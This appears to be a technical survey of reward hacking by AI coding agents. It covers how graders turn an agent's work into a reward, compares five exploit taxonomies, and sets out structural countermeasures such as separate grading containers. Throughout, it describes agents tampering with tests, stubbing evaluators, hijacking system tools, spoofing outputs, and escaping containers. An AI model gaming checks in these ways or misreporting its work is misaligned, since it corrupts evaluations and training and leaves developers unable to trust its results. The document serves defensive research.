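# Reward exploit families and the design changes that remove them

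## How an environment turns an agent's work into a reward

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line. It reads and edits files, runs programs and responds to the results. Developers train and test agents in environments. An environment has a task, a workspace where the agent does the task, and a grader, which is the code or model that assigns the reward. The workspace is usually a container, a sealed-off portion of a computer with its own files and programs. The reward is a number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because grading is automatic, developers can run thousands of attempts without a person looking at any of them.

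Agents sometimes collect the reward without doing the task as intended, which the research literature mostly calls reward hacking. Each way of doing this is an exploit. For example, an agent might alter the tests, find the expected answers, or submit a malformed result that the grader accepts. Exploits that share a mechanism form an exploit family, though researchers disagree about how to divide the families.

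In a test, an exploit inflates the score, so the score overstates the ability the model showed. In training, the algorithm reinforces whatever earned the reward, so the model learns the exploit. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic produced this effect deliberately in August 2026 by training a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model readily cheats on graded tasks. On requests that showed no sign of hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. The bad behaviour returned when the researchers told the model it would be graded and left a grader in plain sight. Because the team deliberately chose bad environments, the study does not measure how much models learn to exploit rewards in ordinary training.

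A comparison of two existing models gives a similar result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks. The models share a base architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

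### Six stages from task to score

In a small example task, an agent has to repair a Python script that totals a shop's orders for each customer but wrongly counts refunded orders. The grader will run the script on several order files and compare its totals with the correct ones. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a task to its score into six stages: setup, the agent's work, handoff, grading, reward collection, and release. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, provides a practical example of these stages. Popular benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, ship through its registry, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

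During setup, the framework builds the container, places the faulty script and some sample orders in it, and gives the agent a written instruction. In the format described in Harbor's *Task Structure*, a configuration file also sets time limits, processor and memory allowances, and internet access. The example there gives the agent 120 seconds, one processor, two gigabytes of memory, and internet access. The agent will be able to read almost anything the task's author leaves in the container. A stray file of correct totals would give away the answer, as would a version history that contains the repaired script.

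The agent can then usually run any command that its user account permits, so it can read and edit the script, install packages, change settings, start background processes and, where the network allows, download files. A human programmer would need most of these powers for the same repair, but they become a problem when the agent can reach something that belongs to the grader. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, puts its test files in a workspace that the agent can access, as Thaman points out. Harbor copies the tests into the container at run time, and a task's author can have the agent and the grader run as different users. In its shared mode, however, Harbor still keeps both in one container. Settings meant only for the grader, such as a password for a grading service, exist there only while the grader runs, but the agent and the grader still use the same files.

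The handoff is the point at which the agent's work passes to the grader. The term also refers to the declared set of files that may be passed on, and a shared container has hardly any such limit. Harbor's *Overview* shows the agent and the grader acting in turn on the same environment, so the grader inherits every file the agent changed and any process it left running. On 15 May 2026, Harbor (2026) introduced an optional separate grading environment, a container or machine in which the agent never worked. It receives only the files that the task author lists. For the order task, the repaired script would be enough. However, the grader cannot examine the agent's running processes or any unlisted file, so a task that asks for a working web server, for instance, needs some other form of evidence.

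Limiting which files an agent can submit does not guarantee that their contents are harmless. Zheng and colleagues describe a run from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3 in which the agent had to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The grader was isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the source file the agent was allowed to submit contained a setting that turned off the decisive check, so an invalid proof received the full reward.

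In a typical Harbor task, a test script then grades the work by installing what it needs, running the tests and converting their result into a 1 or a 0. If the script runs in the agent's container, it depends on programs, libraries and configuration that the agent may have altered, even if the tests are untouched. A separate container does not fully protect grading in the order task, because the grader must run the agent's script, so code that the agent wrote still executes during grading.

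The agent's access to the expected result also matters. Hidden data are expected answers and unreleased test inputs that the agent cannot reach. In Thaman's benchmark, the grader runs outside the agent's container, reads submissions from one output folder, and calculates the correct results itself on hidden data instead of relying on results the agent reports. This method is called recomputation. For the order task, the grader would calculate each customer's total from the orders and ignore any file in which the agent declares that its totals are correct.

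The agent can also influence grading by causing a crash, a timeout or output the grader can't read. A grader fails closed if these failures earn no reward. It fails open if they can earn one, for example because the code treats "no test reported an error" as success when no test ran.

A Harbor test script writes the reward to a file inside the environment where it runs, and the framework then reads that file. When the agent shares that container and can write to the file, it can tamper with the reward too. In the older Terminal-Bench format, according to Harbor, code outside the task read the text that the tests printed and translated it into pass or fail. That format needed no reward file, but it relied on printed text, which submitted code may be able to imitate.

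Training works in much the same way. In Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the training software starts the task's container for each attempt, passes the model's commands into it, runs the task's tests in the container once at the end, and uses the resulting number as the reward. A weakness that would distort a benchmark score can therefore also distort the reward used to train the model.

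In the last step, the environment releases logs, scores and feedback, and resets for the next run. At this point, one attempt can affect later ones. A log that prints the correct totals whenever a test fails is useful to the task's author, but it reveals the answers if a later attempt can read it. Leftover files can do the same. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every attempt and reports that, in some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier attempts.

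### Flaws, patches and structural countermeasures

A flaw is a weakness in an environment that makes an exploit possible, whether or not an agent uses it. In another Terminal-Bench 3 task, which Zheng and colleagues examined, agents had to match telecom records that referred to the same customer. The correct groupings were available in a public repository, and the agents had internet access. One agent built a proper matching program from the records it had received. Another downloaded the groupings and converted them to the required format. Both runs received the same reward. The flaw was present in both runs, but only the second agent exploited it.

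This case also shows a limit of isolation. The copied answer was the right kind of file, came through the permitted handoff, and passed all ten tests. The failure was in semantic adequacy, which is whether passing the grader's checks means that the agent did the intended task. A grader that receives only the final file cannot distinguish an inferred answer from an identical copied one.

A patch is a repair that blocks one known exploit in one task or grader. After the Lean run, for example, a patch would reject any submission that contains the offending setting. Zheng and colleagues object that this treats a single symptom. It leaves undecided which generated files may enter grading and what should happen when the grader reads other configuration that the agent wrote. A structural countermeasure is a design change that makes a whole exploit family impossible or worthless without targeting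 any particular exploit.

Three tests distinguish a structural countermeasure from a patch:

- It names no particular exploit. A ban on one Lean setting fails here, because the next agent can look for another setting with the same effect.
- It carries over to other tasks. A separate grading environment protects the tests of the order task and those of a database task in the same way, although each author must still decide which files to hand over.
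- It holds when the agent knows how grading works. Moving the reward file to an unusual folder fails as soon as an agent finds the folder or reads the framework's documentation.

Cryptographers have long applied a similar standard, Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a cipher should remain secure even when everything about it except the key is public. In grading, the hidden data correspond to the key. An agent can know how the grader compares customer totals, as long as it cannot access the expected totals.

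Even a sound design change may close only some of the routes to an exploit. A change removes a route by construction if it makes the route impossible, and narrows it if it only makes the route harder to use. When grading runs in a separate container, the agent cannot edit the grader's copy of the tests while it works because it cannot reach them. Giving the agent and the grader different user accounts in a shared container only narrows that route, since every relevant file must have the correct permissions and the agent must never gain wider rights. In the telecom task, cutting off the internet would have removed the download route, whereas blocking the one known repository would only have narrowed it, since the agent could still have downloaded any copy hosted elsewhere.

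Each of these judgements covers only one route. In the Lean run, the grader was isolated, but the exploit came through the handoff. The judgements also assume that the underlying software works. Zheng and colleagues explicitly trust the operating system and the container software to enforce the restrictions they report, so a way out of the container would undo the guarantee.

Developers can also leave the environment as it is and try to change the model's behaviour, either by prompting it or by training it against exploits. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes prompts ranging from an open invitation to exploit the grader to the instruction "do not resort to reward hacks". Both methods may make a model less likely to use a flaw, but the flaw remains, and another model, or the same model under a different prompt, could still use it. In an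 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports a renewed effort to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, alongside more alignment training. It also warns that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

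## How researchers have classified exploits

The oldest classifications of reward hacking predate coding agents and sort it by general cause. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed reward hacking among five practical research problems and traced it to causes such as a measure that stops tracking the real goal once a system optimises for it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues separated agents that change the function computing the reward from agents that change the information this function receives, and proposed design principles that remove the incentive for each. *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026) divides exploits into those caused by a flawed reward and those caused by an environment that gave the agent too much freedom. In the order task, a test that checks only one customer's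 total would be a flawed reward, and a test file that the agent can edit would give it too much freedom.

Five classifications from 2026 are more detailed. Two sort exploits by what the agent did, one by the weakness in the environment, and two by the boundary or property of the evaluation that failed. One exploit can therefore have a label from each of the five.

### What the agent did

Thaman ran 13 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, and classified each run from its logs. Fixed rules looked at the commands the agent ran, the files it read or changed, and any mismatch between its results and the recomputed ones. There are six categories:

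- Leakage: the agent takes the answer, or a decisive intermediate value, from information that lies near the task but is not part of it.
- Tampering: the agent changes code or state that the measurement depends on, such as a scoring script, an imported function or a configuration value.
- Sequence manipulation: the agent skips required earlier work, for example by fabricating an intermediate file or a completion marker.
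- Proxy gaming and parser exploits: the agent aims at a shallow format check or a stand-in measure, such as a running time that it reports itself.
- Special-casing: the agent fits its solution to checks that it can see or guess, for example by hard-coding answers for known inputs.
- Denial of evaluation: the agent tries to avoid a bad score by causing a timeout or a crash, or by filling the memory or disk. Thaman's grader fails closed, but these attempts still count as exploits.

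Thaman records every category that applies to a run and picks the most serious as the primary one, in this fixed order: tampering, denial of evaluation, sequence manipulation, leakage, proxy gaming, special-casing. The primary category may therefore not describe the action that earned the reward. If an agent working on the order task copies the totals from a stray file and also edits the scoring script, the run counts as tampering, even if the copied totals alone would have earned the reward.

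To check the rules, Thaman read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false positives, all borderline cases where the agent had listed a folder without using what it found there. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit, although a sample of 50 could easily miss exploits that occur in a few per cent of runs.

Sequence manipulation was the most common category, at 31% of exploits. The paper is inconsistent about the second most common, which is leakage (24%) in the main text but tampering (19%) in an appendix figure caption. According to both passages, the top two categories make up over half of all exploits. Since 31% and 19% add up to only 50%, the caption probably skips leakage and names the third most common category.

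These shares also depend on the benchmark and the model. Many of the benchmark's tasks form chains of up to seven steps, which gives agents steps to skip, and the agents had no network access, so they could not look up answers online. Tampering was the most common category for o3, sequence manipulation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and leakage for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which both rarely used exploits.

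*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) also labels what agents did, but the researchers provoked the exploits. They took 1,860 tasks from five public terminal benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass the grader without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 candidate tasks, and a second round with more attempts per task confirmed 331 of them as exploitable. The dataset includes between 13% and 24% of each benchmark's tasks. It contains 3,632 exploit trajectories (full records of runs) from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, plus 2,352 trajectories of ordinary successful runs for comparison. Each exploit trajectory has one or more of eleven strategy labels.

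| Strategy | Exploit trajectories | Share of 3,632 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow-implementation | 2,243 | 62% | Passes the tests without any real logic |
| Output-spoofing | 1,071 | 29% | Fabricates the expected output without computing it |
| Constraint-loophole | 849 | 23% | Meets the wording of the task but not its intent |
| Structural-extraction | 529 | 15% | Reads the grader's source or the answers |
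| Binary-hijacking | 428 | 12% | Replaces or alters programs, standard libraries or system tools |
| Algorithmic-simplification | 339 | 9% | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass |
| Mutable-input-tampering | 322 | 9% | Changes shared state through a side channel |
| Keyword-gaming | 312 | 9% | Adds unused code to satisfy a check of the source text |
| Metric-spoofing | 236 | 6% | Manipulates timers, counters or scores |
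| Security-downgrading | 80 | 2% | Weakens security while reporting compliance |
| Deceptive-rationalization | 38 | 1% | Presents the exploit as legitimate work |

The counts add up to 6,447, or about 1.8 labels per trajectory. Part of the overlap comes from labels that describe different aspects of a run. A single run could be labeled hollow-implementation for what the agent handed in, binary-hijacking for how it got past the tests, and deceptive-rationalization for how it presented its work.

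Because the prompt asked for exploits, the counts do not measure how often agents use each strategy without being asked. They are also skewed towards one model's habits. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,495 of the exploits and solved a task honestly only 38 times under the adversarial prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,119 exploits and 1,027 honest solutions.

### Why behaviour is a poor guide to repairs

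Thaman's tampering category includes both editing the grader's script and replacing functions that the grader imports. Suppose that the tests in the order task report a pass although the totals are wrong. This counts as tampering if the agent edited the test file while it worked, which it could do because the file was in its container. It also counts if the agent left the test file alone but wrote a script that changed the comparison as soon as the grader ran that script.

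A separate grading environment removes the first route by construction but leaves the second open, because the grader still has to run the script. Closing the second route requires a design such as split verification, which runs the submitted code in one environment and judges its outputs in another that holds the expected answers.

Exploits in different behaviour categories can also have the same fix. Reading answers from the grader's folder is leakage and editing the tests in that folder is tampering, but keeping the folder out of the agent's container stops both. Behaviour categories are useful for detecting exploits and comparing models, but a developer deciding what to change needs to know which access made the exploit possible.

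### What made the exploit possible

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify flaws into eight recurring patterns, which they found by reviewing reported exploits and looking for the root cause of each. BenchJack, their automated auditor, searches benchmark code for these patterns.

- V1, isolation failure: the agent and the grader share an environment, or even a process.
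- V2, answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference solution, either on disk or at a public address. One part of NetArena, a network-management benchmark, had all 5,000 of its questions and answers in a public repository.
- V3, remote code execution into the grader: the grader parses or executes data that the agent controls. In AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, the grader could treat part of a submitted answer as program code.
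- V4, prompt injection of a grading model: a submission contains text that a language model acting as the grader may follow as an instruction.
- V5, weak string matching: the grader looks for the right words or values and ignores the rest, so an answer that lists many likely values can pass.
- V6, evaluation logic gaps: the scoring code omits or mishandles a check. In MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, an error during scoring produced a missing score, and later code did not treat this as a failure.
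- V7, trusting untrusted output: the grader relies on a signal that the agent could have influenced, such as a test log or a reward file.
- V8, excessive permissions: the agent has powers that the task does not require, such as administrator rights or unrestricted internet access.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks, most of them in V2, V3, V6 and V7. The number of flaws in a class is a poor guide to how much damage the class does. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. V1 flaws were less common but tended to expose every task at once, while V3 and V6 flaws were numerous and mostly needed a separate exploit for each case. Among the major flaws that Wang and colleagues identified behind BenchJack's working exploits, V1 and V7 each appeared in four of the ten benchmarks, and V4 and V8 appeared in none. Some of the 219 flaws may not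 be exploitable on their own, and V8 flaws mostly make other flaws worse.

The classes overlap. In SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, a submission can include a configuration file that the test program loads automatically and that rewrites the test results. Wang and colleagues use this exploit as their model example of V1, but their results table lists the benchmark's major flaw as V7. The label matters because V1 calls for better separation, while V7 calls for a grader that doesn't rely on the test log. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes the SWE-bench grader as applying the submission in a fresh container and then reading the verdict from the log. If that description is right, V7 is the better label, because the harmful file travels with the submission into any container where the grader applies it.

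### Which boundary failed

Houlamy and colleagues group documented attacks by the property of the evaluation that each one violates. They collected the attacks from benchmark audits, studies of reward hacking, evaluation logs, an incident report and older work on grading programming competitions. They define six attack classes and assign each to one of four security goals for SplitBench, their framework for split verification.

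- Mutual isolation requires the agent and the grader to run in separate environments with a single defined channel between them. Disclosure of evaluation information and tampering with acceptance checks both violate it.
- Verdict integrity requires that only the grader decide whether an attempt passes, even if the agent's code controls the environment where the tests run. Forged observations violate it when the grader accepts a false report of success. Malicious evidence violates it when an output attacks the component that reads it.
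- Test case isolation requires that one test leave nothing behind for another. Cross-case interference violates it. In a Terminal-Bench task that called for one program to work in both Python and C, the Python part could replace the compiled C program before the grader tested it.
- Access control limits the agent to resources that the task explicitly allows. Access-policy misuse violates it, either through a forbidden destination or through improper use of a permitted service.

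This grouping separates the two runs that Thaman's scheme puts together. Editing the test file counts as tampering with acceptance checks, and using a script to falsify results during grading counts as forging observations. Each class corresponds to a security goal, and each goal to part of a design. An attack can still belong to several classes. Houlamy and colleagues leave out weak acceptance conditions because they consider the task's author responsible for making sure the tests capture the task. An agent that passes inadequate tests with a hard-coded answer therefore falls outside all six classes.

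Zheng and colleagues use the strictest rule for grouping. For each reported failure, they reconstruct the path from the agent's influence to the final score, then ask which boundary let that influence through and what evidence would distinguish it from legitimate influence. They group two failures together only if both break the same boundary condition and need the same evidence and the same repair, even if the points of attack are similar. This rule produces seven dimensions.

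| Dimension | Requirement | A failure in the order task |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation integrity | Protected information stays hidden from the agent | The correct totals are in the workspace |
| I2, authority integrity | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent edits the test file |
| I3, handoff integrity | The agent's work reaches the grader only through declared files | An undeclared settings file enters grading along with the script |
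| I4, reward provenance | The score comes from the grader's own trusted output | The framework reads a reward file that the agent wrote |
| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, malformed outputs and skipped checks earn no reward | The script crashes the tests and the attempt passes |
| I6, release and reset integrity | Logs, feedback and leftover files neither reveal protected information nor affect later runs | A log from an earlier attempt lists the correct totals |
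| I7, semantic adequacy | Passing means that the agent did the intended task | A script with hard-coded totals passes |

The infrastructure can supply evidence about I1 to I6, for instance by recording which files the agent read and where the score came from, but I7 requires a judgement about what the task meant.

Even these dimensions do not fully satisfy the rule. I1 covers both a file of correct totals in the workspace and a public copy of them on the internet. Both break the condition that the agent must not see the totals, but they need different repairs, because deleting the file leaves the public copy within reach and cutting off the network leaves the file. SplitBench comes closer to dividing exploits by repair here, because it has a separate class for misuse of network access.

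### Aligning the classifications

The table below matches the five schemes with six exploit families, which are divided mainly by the design change each one calls for. Zheng and colleagues published a translation between the V and I categories, and the remaining matches follow from the definitions. A label appears in more than one row if its definition covers more than one family.

| Exploit family | Thaman | Bercovich and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Houlamy and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
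|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the grader or the files it relies on | Tampering | Binary-hijacking, mutable-input-tampering | V1, V7, V8 | Tampering with acceptance checks | I2, I4 |
| False results from submitted code that the grader must run | Tampering | Binary-hijacking | V3, V7 | Forged observations, cross-case interference | I3 leading to I2 or I4 |
| Finding the answers instead of working them out | Leakage | Structural-extraction | V2, V8 | Disclosure of evaluation information, access-policy misuse | I1, I6 |
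| Hard-coded answers and solutions that only pass the tests | Special-casing | Hollow-implementation, output-spoofing, algorithmic-simplification, constraint-loophole | V6 | Out of scope | I7 |
| Malformed outputs and fabricated steps that a checker accepts | Sequence manipulation, proxy gaming | Output-spoofing, keyword-gaming | V4, V5, V6 | Malicious evidence | I3, I5, I7 |
| Manipulating timers, resource limits and failures | Denial of evaluation, proxy gaming | Metric-spoofing | V6 | Malicious evidence | I2, I4, I5 |

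Two of the strategies that Bercovich and colleagues list have no row in the table. Deceptive-rationalization concerns how an agent talks about an exploit, and security-downgrading concerns the content of particular tasks.

The schemes agree most on finding the answers, which each covers with at least one dedicated label. They differ most on solutions that only pass the tests. Hollow-implementation is by far the most common strategy in Terminal Wrench, and Zheng and colleagues call I7 the largest class of real reward hacking. SplitBench excludes this family, and BenchJack covers it mainly through V6, a broad class that also includes mishandled errors. Both SplitBench and BenchJack start from computer security, which is chiefly concerned with who can access or change what, but an agent can exploit a weak test even when every permission is correct.

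Frequencies from different schemes are not directly comparable. Thaman counts exploits in runs, Bercovich and colleagues count overlapping labels on provoked runs, and Wang and colleagues count flaws in code, whether or not an agent has ever used them. V3 could therefore account for many flaws but very few actual exploits.

### Exploits that cross categories or fit none

Zheng and colleagues apply their dimensions to the individual links of an exploit and call an ordered chain of links an episode. From more than 31,000 public runs, they selected 456 with complete records, and three annotators independently reviewed each one. They found exploits in 314 of these runs, with 419 episodes in total. Of the 314, 80 had more than one independent episode.

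The resulting share of 69% does not estimate how often agents exploit graders, because the corpus is a selection and includes exploits that someone had elicited. The share also mostly reflects one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, which supplied 383 of the trajectories. Another 55 come from SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, and 18 from ClawsBench, which simulates office software. Weak tests (I7) and control over the grader's files or state (I2) dominated in Terminal-Bench 3. Exposed information (I1) tied with I7 as the most common category in SkillsBench and accounted for nearly all cases in ClawsBench.

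A single label for a whole run would also hide the legitimate progress that agents usually made on the task before an exploit. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76%.

In 110 episodes, the exploit entered at a different link from the one that produced the outcome, and in 106 of these the two links belonged to different dimensions. I1 was the first link in 69 chains and the last in four, while I4 and I5 together were first in five and last in 77. The most common combinations were I2 to I4 (24 episodes), I2 to I5 (21) and I3 to I5 (13).

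In a chain from I2 to I5, the agent alters a file that the grader needs, the grader breaks, and the failure counts as a pass. Such an episode belongs in two rows of the table of families, because a label that records only the writable file or only the fail-open grader misses the other flaw. Fixing either flaw would stop this chain but leave the other open to a different exploit.

Converting findings from one scheme to another also loses information. Zheng and colleagues ran BenchJack on the tasks in their corpus and mapped its findings to their own seven dimensions, counting a match only if there was a concrete path from the flaw to the reward. A V1 finding can match any of five dimensions, depending on what the shared environment exposes, or none if it reports only that the agent and the grader share a container. Most findings matched no dimension, and 78% of the matches were to three of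 the seven. BenchJack's eight flaw classes therefore covered much less of the reward path than their number suggests.

That result comes from a comparison in which Zheng and colleagues also evaluated their own competing system. They turned off BenchJack's exploit generation, which might have supplied some of the missing paths, and measured BenchJack against categories they had designed. The people who did the translation worked blind, which lowers the risk of bias but does not make the categories neutral.

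The annotators also recorded the first visible condition that made each exploit possible, such as a writable grader file or an exposed answer. These conditions form a separate list from the seven dimensions, and 43% of the cases fitted none of them. In roughly half of these unclassified cases, the agent had mistakenly relied on something about the workspace that the grader never used. In about another fifth, the grader loaded a submitted file in a format that can execute code when opened, which let the agent's code run during grading. Zheng and colleagues propose this as a new condition related to I3. It is hard to classify because the file may be exactly what the task asked for and cause a problem only when the grader opens it.

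## Changing the grader or the files it relies on

An agent that tampers with grading leaves the task undone and changes something that determines the reward. It finds out what the grader will read or run, alters part of it while it still has access to the workspace, and then ends its attempt so that grading begins. In the order task, the agent could rewrite the tests to accept any totals, replace the function that compares them, or swap a program that the test script calls.

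The most direct way to change the grader is to edit the tests. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, gives agents tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Houlamy and colleagues report that some agents passed by modifying the tests. In another evaluation, an agent commented out a failing check inside the code it had to repair.

Agents also edit tests in ordinary runs, since programmers normally update tests along with their code, and these edits can change the verdict whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Houlamy and colleagues collected attempts by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. They graded the same files with each benchmark's own grader and with SplitBench, and the verdicts differed in 18 of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of the 18, the agent had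 changed test files to fit its code or had added tests that did not compile. The original grader ran the test files the agent had left, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own copies.

An agent can also leave the tests alone and replace the code that evaluates its answers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On a task built from programming-contest problems, OpenAI's model o3 replaced the real evaluator with a stub, a stand-in function that reports success without evaluating anything. The first version failed because the scoring script called the function in a way the stub did not support. The model corrected the mismatch and submitted a minimal program for each problem, which the stub passed every time.

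METR found exploits of any kind in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 on HCAST, its broader task collection, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests one reason may be that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they use different supporting software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of visible scoring code.

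An agent can leave the grader's files intact and replace a system tool they rely on. Houlamy and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench case in which the agent replaced the download utility that the test script later used to install the test runner. The replacement installed a modified runner that reported success regardless of what the agent had done. Bercovich and colleagues call this strategy binary-hijacking. The exploits in their dataset depend on the individual task rather than on the framework that runs it, which makes them harder to patch.

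All of these exploits work because grading depends on something the agent can write to. The test file is the most visible example, but running it also requires a test runner, libraries, settings files, system programs, and the list of folders where the system looks for those programs. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, writable grader state was the most common enabling condition that the annotators could classify, and it enabled most of the cases in which an agent gained control over something belonging to the grader.

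Houlamy and colleagues argue that a stronger sandbox would not solve this problem by itself. The exploits use access that the benchmark grants. A virtual machine would enforce the same permissions more reliably, but the exploits would still work until someone changed the permissions.

### Countermeasures from weakest to strongest

Instructions to the agent do little to prevent exploits. METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling it to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. The remaining countermeasures change the environment instead.

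**Restoring test files.** The SWE-bench grader restores every file named in the official test patch (the test changes from the real repair), which removes any edits the agent made to those files. Wang and colleagues point out that the grader does not reset other files the agent created, so the submitted settings file that rewrites the test results survives.

Restoring the tests undoes earlier edits to the listed files, but if grading takes place in the agent's container, any altered packages, replaced system tools and changed search paths remain. The agent could even have replaced the program that copies the original tests back. A process that the agent left running could also edit the files again after they are restored.

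*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this countermeasure while training two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models with reinforcement learning on a mix of code repair, terminal work, office tasks and feature development. For code repair, the training software restored protected test files before it ran them. The same rule covered all 7,785 repair tasks in the Qwen3.5 training pool, so nobody had to anticipate specific edits in each task. A sample task also included an instruction to leave the test logic unchanged, but because the software restored the files, the reward did not depend on the model obeying it. For feature development, the software applied the agent's patch in an isolated environment and ran the tests there.

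Zhang and colleagues' work shows that restoring the tests is practical for thousands of training tasks. They did not measure the effect of restoring separately, so their results do not show how much tampering it stopped. The exploits they document in these environments involved copying existing solutions, which restored tests do not prevent.

**Read-only mounts.** A framework can attach a folder to the container from outside and have the operating system reject every write to it. This prevents direct edits to the tests and anything else in the folder throughout the run. The agent may still be able to read the tests, and the mount doesn't protect anything the grader uses outside the folder.

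Zheng and colleagues examined which tampering routes survive this measure. Many of them change the software around the tests:

- An import hook is code that runs when a Python program loads a library, and it can supply a different library instead.
- A path change alters the list of folders that the system searches for a program, so that it finds the agent's version first.
- An altered package is an installed library that the agent has edited.

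In the order task, read-only tests could still report a pass if the agent altered the library they use to compare totals. The agent may also be able to change files through a running service that has broader permissions than it does, or put the exploit in the work it submits.

Running the agent as an unprivileged user lets the operating system stop it from changing files that belong to the administrator. These normally include system programs and system-wide packages, so the agent could no longer overwrite the download utility in the Terminal-Bench case. When Zheng and colleagues tested each measure alone, using an unprivileged user removed the tampering routes in roughly half of the exposed tasks, compared with a third for read-only files.

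An agent without administrator rights still needs to write to its own folders, which often contain files that grading uses. These may include a software project's settings and packages, and start-up files that determine the account's search path. The agent can influence any grader that uses these files. Withholding administrator rights also conflicts with tasks that require them, such as configuring a system service.

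**A separate grading environment.** The other measures protect selected files in a container that the agent otherwise controls. A separate grading environment excludes that container's files by default, so a file that the task's author forgot about stays out.

SplitBench, for example, waits for the agent's container to stop and then compares the files in declared folders with their original versions. It lists every changed file with a digest, a short fingerprint of the contents, and limits the number and size of the files. It then copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the task's original container, where the tests run. Background processes and anything the agent changed outside the declared folders, including the replaced download utility, are not copied. The task's author can also exclude test files and leftover compiled files within those folders.

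Zheng and colleagues report that in the Lean run from Terminal-Bench 3, where a submitted setting turned off the proof check, the agent also tried to tamper with stored build files but abandoned the attempt. The edit never entered the handoff, so it had no effect on the reward. Of the six isolation measures they compared, only a separate environment also removed routes through undeclared files and forged reward files.

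The handoff can still carry an exploit, as the setting in the Lean run did, and the risk grows with the number of files it includes. DeepSWE grades in a separate container but first applies the agent's whole patch there, so any file the patch adds is present when the tests run. The SplitBench versions of these tasks exclude test files and are meant to exclude settings files that a test program loads by convention.

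However, a narrower handoff can exclude some submissions and tasks. SplitBench rejected seven attempts by GPT 6.1 Sol on two tasks because the submissions contained symbolic links (files that point to other files), which the converted tasks did not accept. Houlamy and colleagues regard this as an error in the conversions. Some tasks do not fit a file handoff. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, they excluded five that need special privileges or system folders, three that ask for a running process, and two whose results could not be confined to declared folders. The training tasks in *MACO-RL* pose the same difficulty. For example, one asks the agent to build a prediction service and leave the server running.

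Separate containers also do not protect anything that the agent and the grader share over a network. If both install packages from the same server and the agent can change those packages, it can alter the grader's software without entering the grader's container. Such write access is a realistic concern, because agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations used shared credentials on a package server to build a message board and pass notes between runs. In the July 2026 incident, agents also used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the machine underneath, which defeats every container boundary on that machine.

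### Where existing frameworks place the grader

Houlamy and colleagues compared the grading arrangements of several frameworks and benchmarks. Inspect AI is the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, and the Task Standard is METR's format for packaging tasks. The table lists what an agent could still use to influence grading in each arrangement.

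| Framework | Where grading takes place | What the agent can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | On the machine where the agent worked | Files and tools left on that machine |
| Harbor, shared mode (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | In the agent's container | Files, tools and processes left in the container |
| Inspect AI | Scoring code runs on the host, but usually runs submitted code in the agent's sandbox | Files, tools and processes left in the sandbox |
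| METR Task Standard | In the agent's container, under a different user | Anything that grading uses and the agent's account can write |
| SWE-bench harness | In a fresh container, after applying the agent's patch | Files that the patch adds, and the test log |
| Harbor, separate mode (DeepSWE v1.1) | In a separate container, after applying the agent's patch | Files that the patch adds |
| SplitBench | Tests run in a fresh container, and a component outside it decides the verdict | The submitted files and the outputs of submitted code |

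Moving only the final score calculation out of the agent's reach leaves its inputs exposed. In Inspect AI, the agent cannot edit a scorer that runs on the host, but if that scorer runs tests in the agent's sandbox, the results still depend on libraries and tools within the agent's reach.

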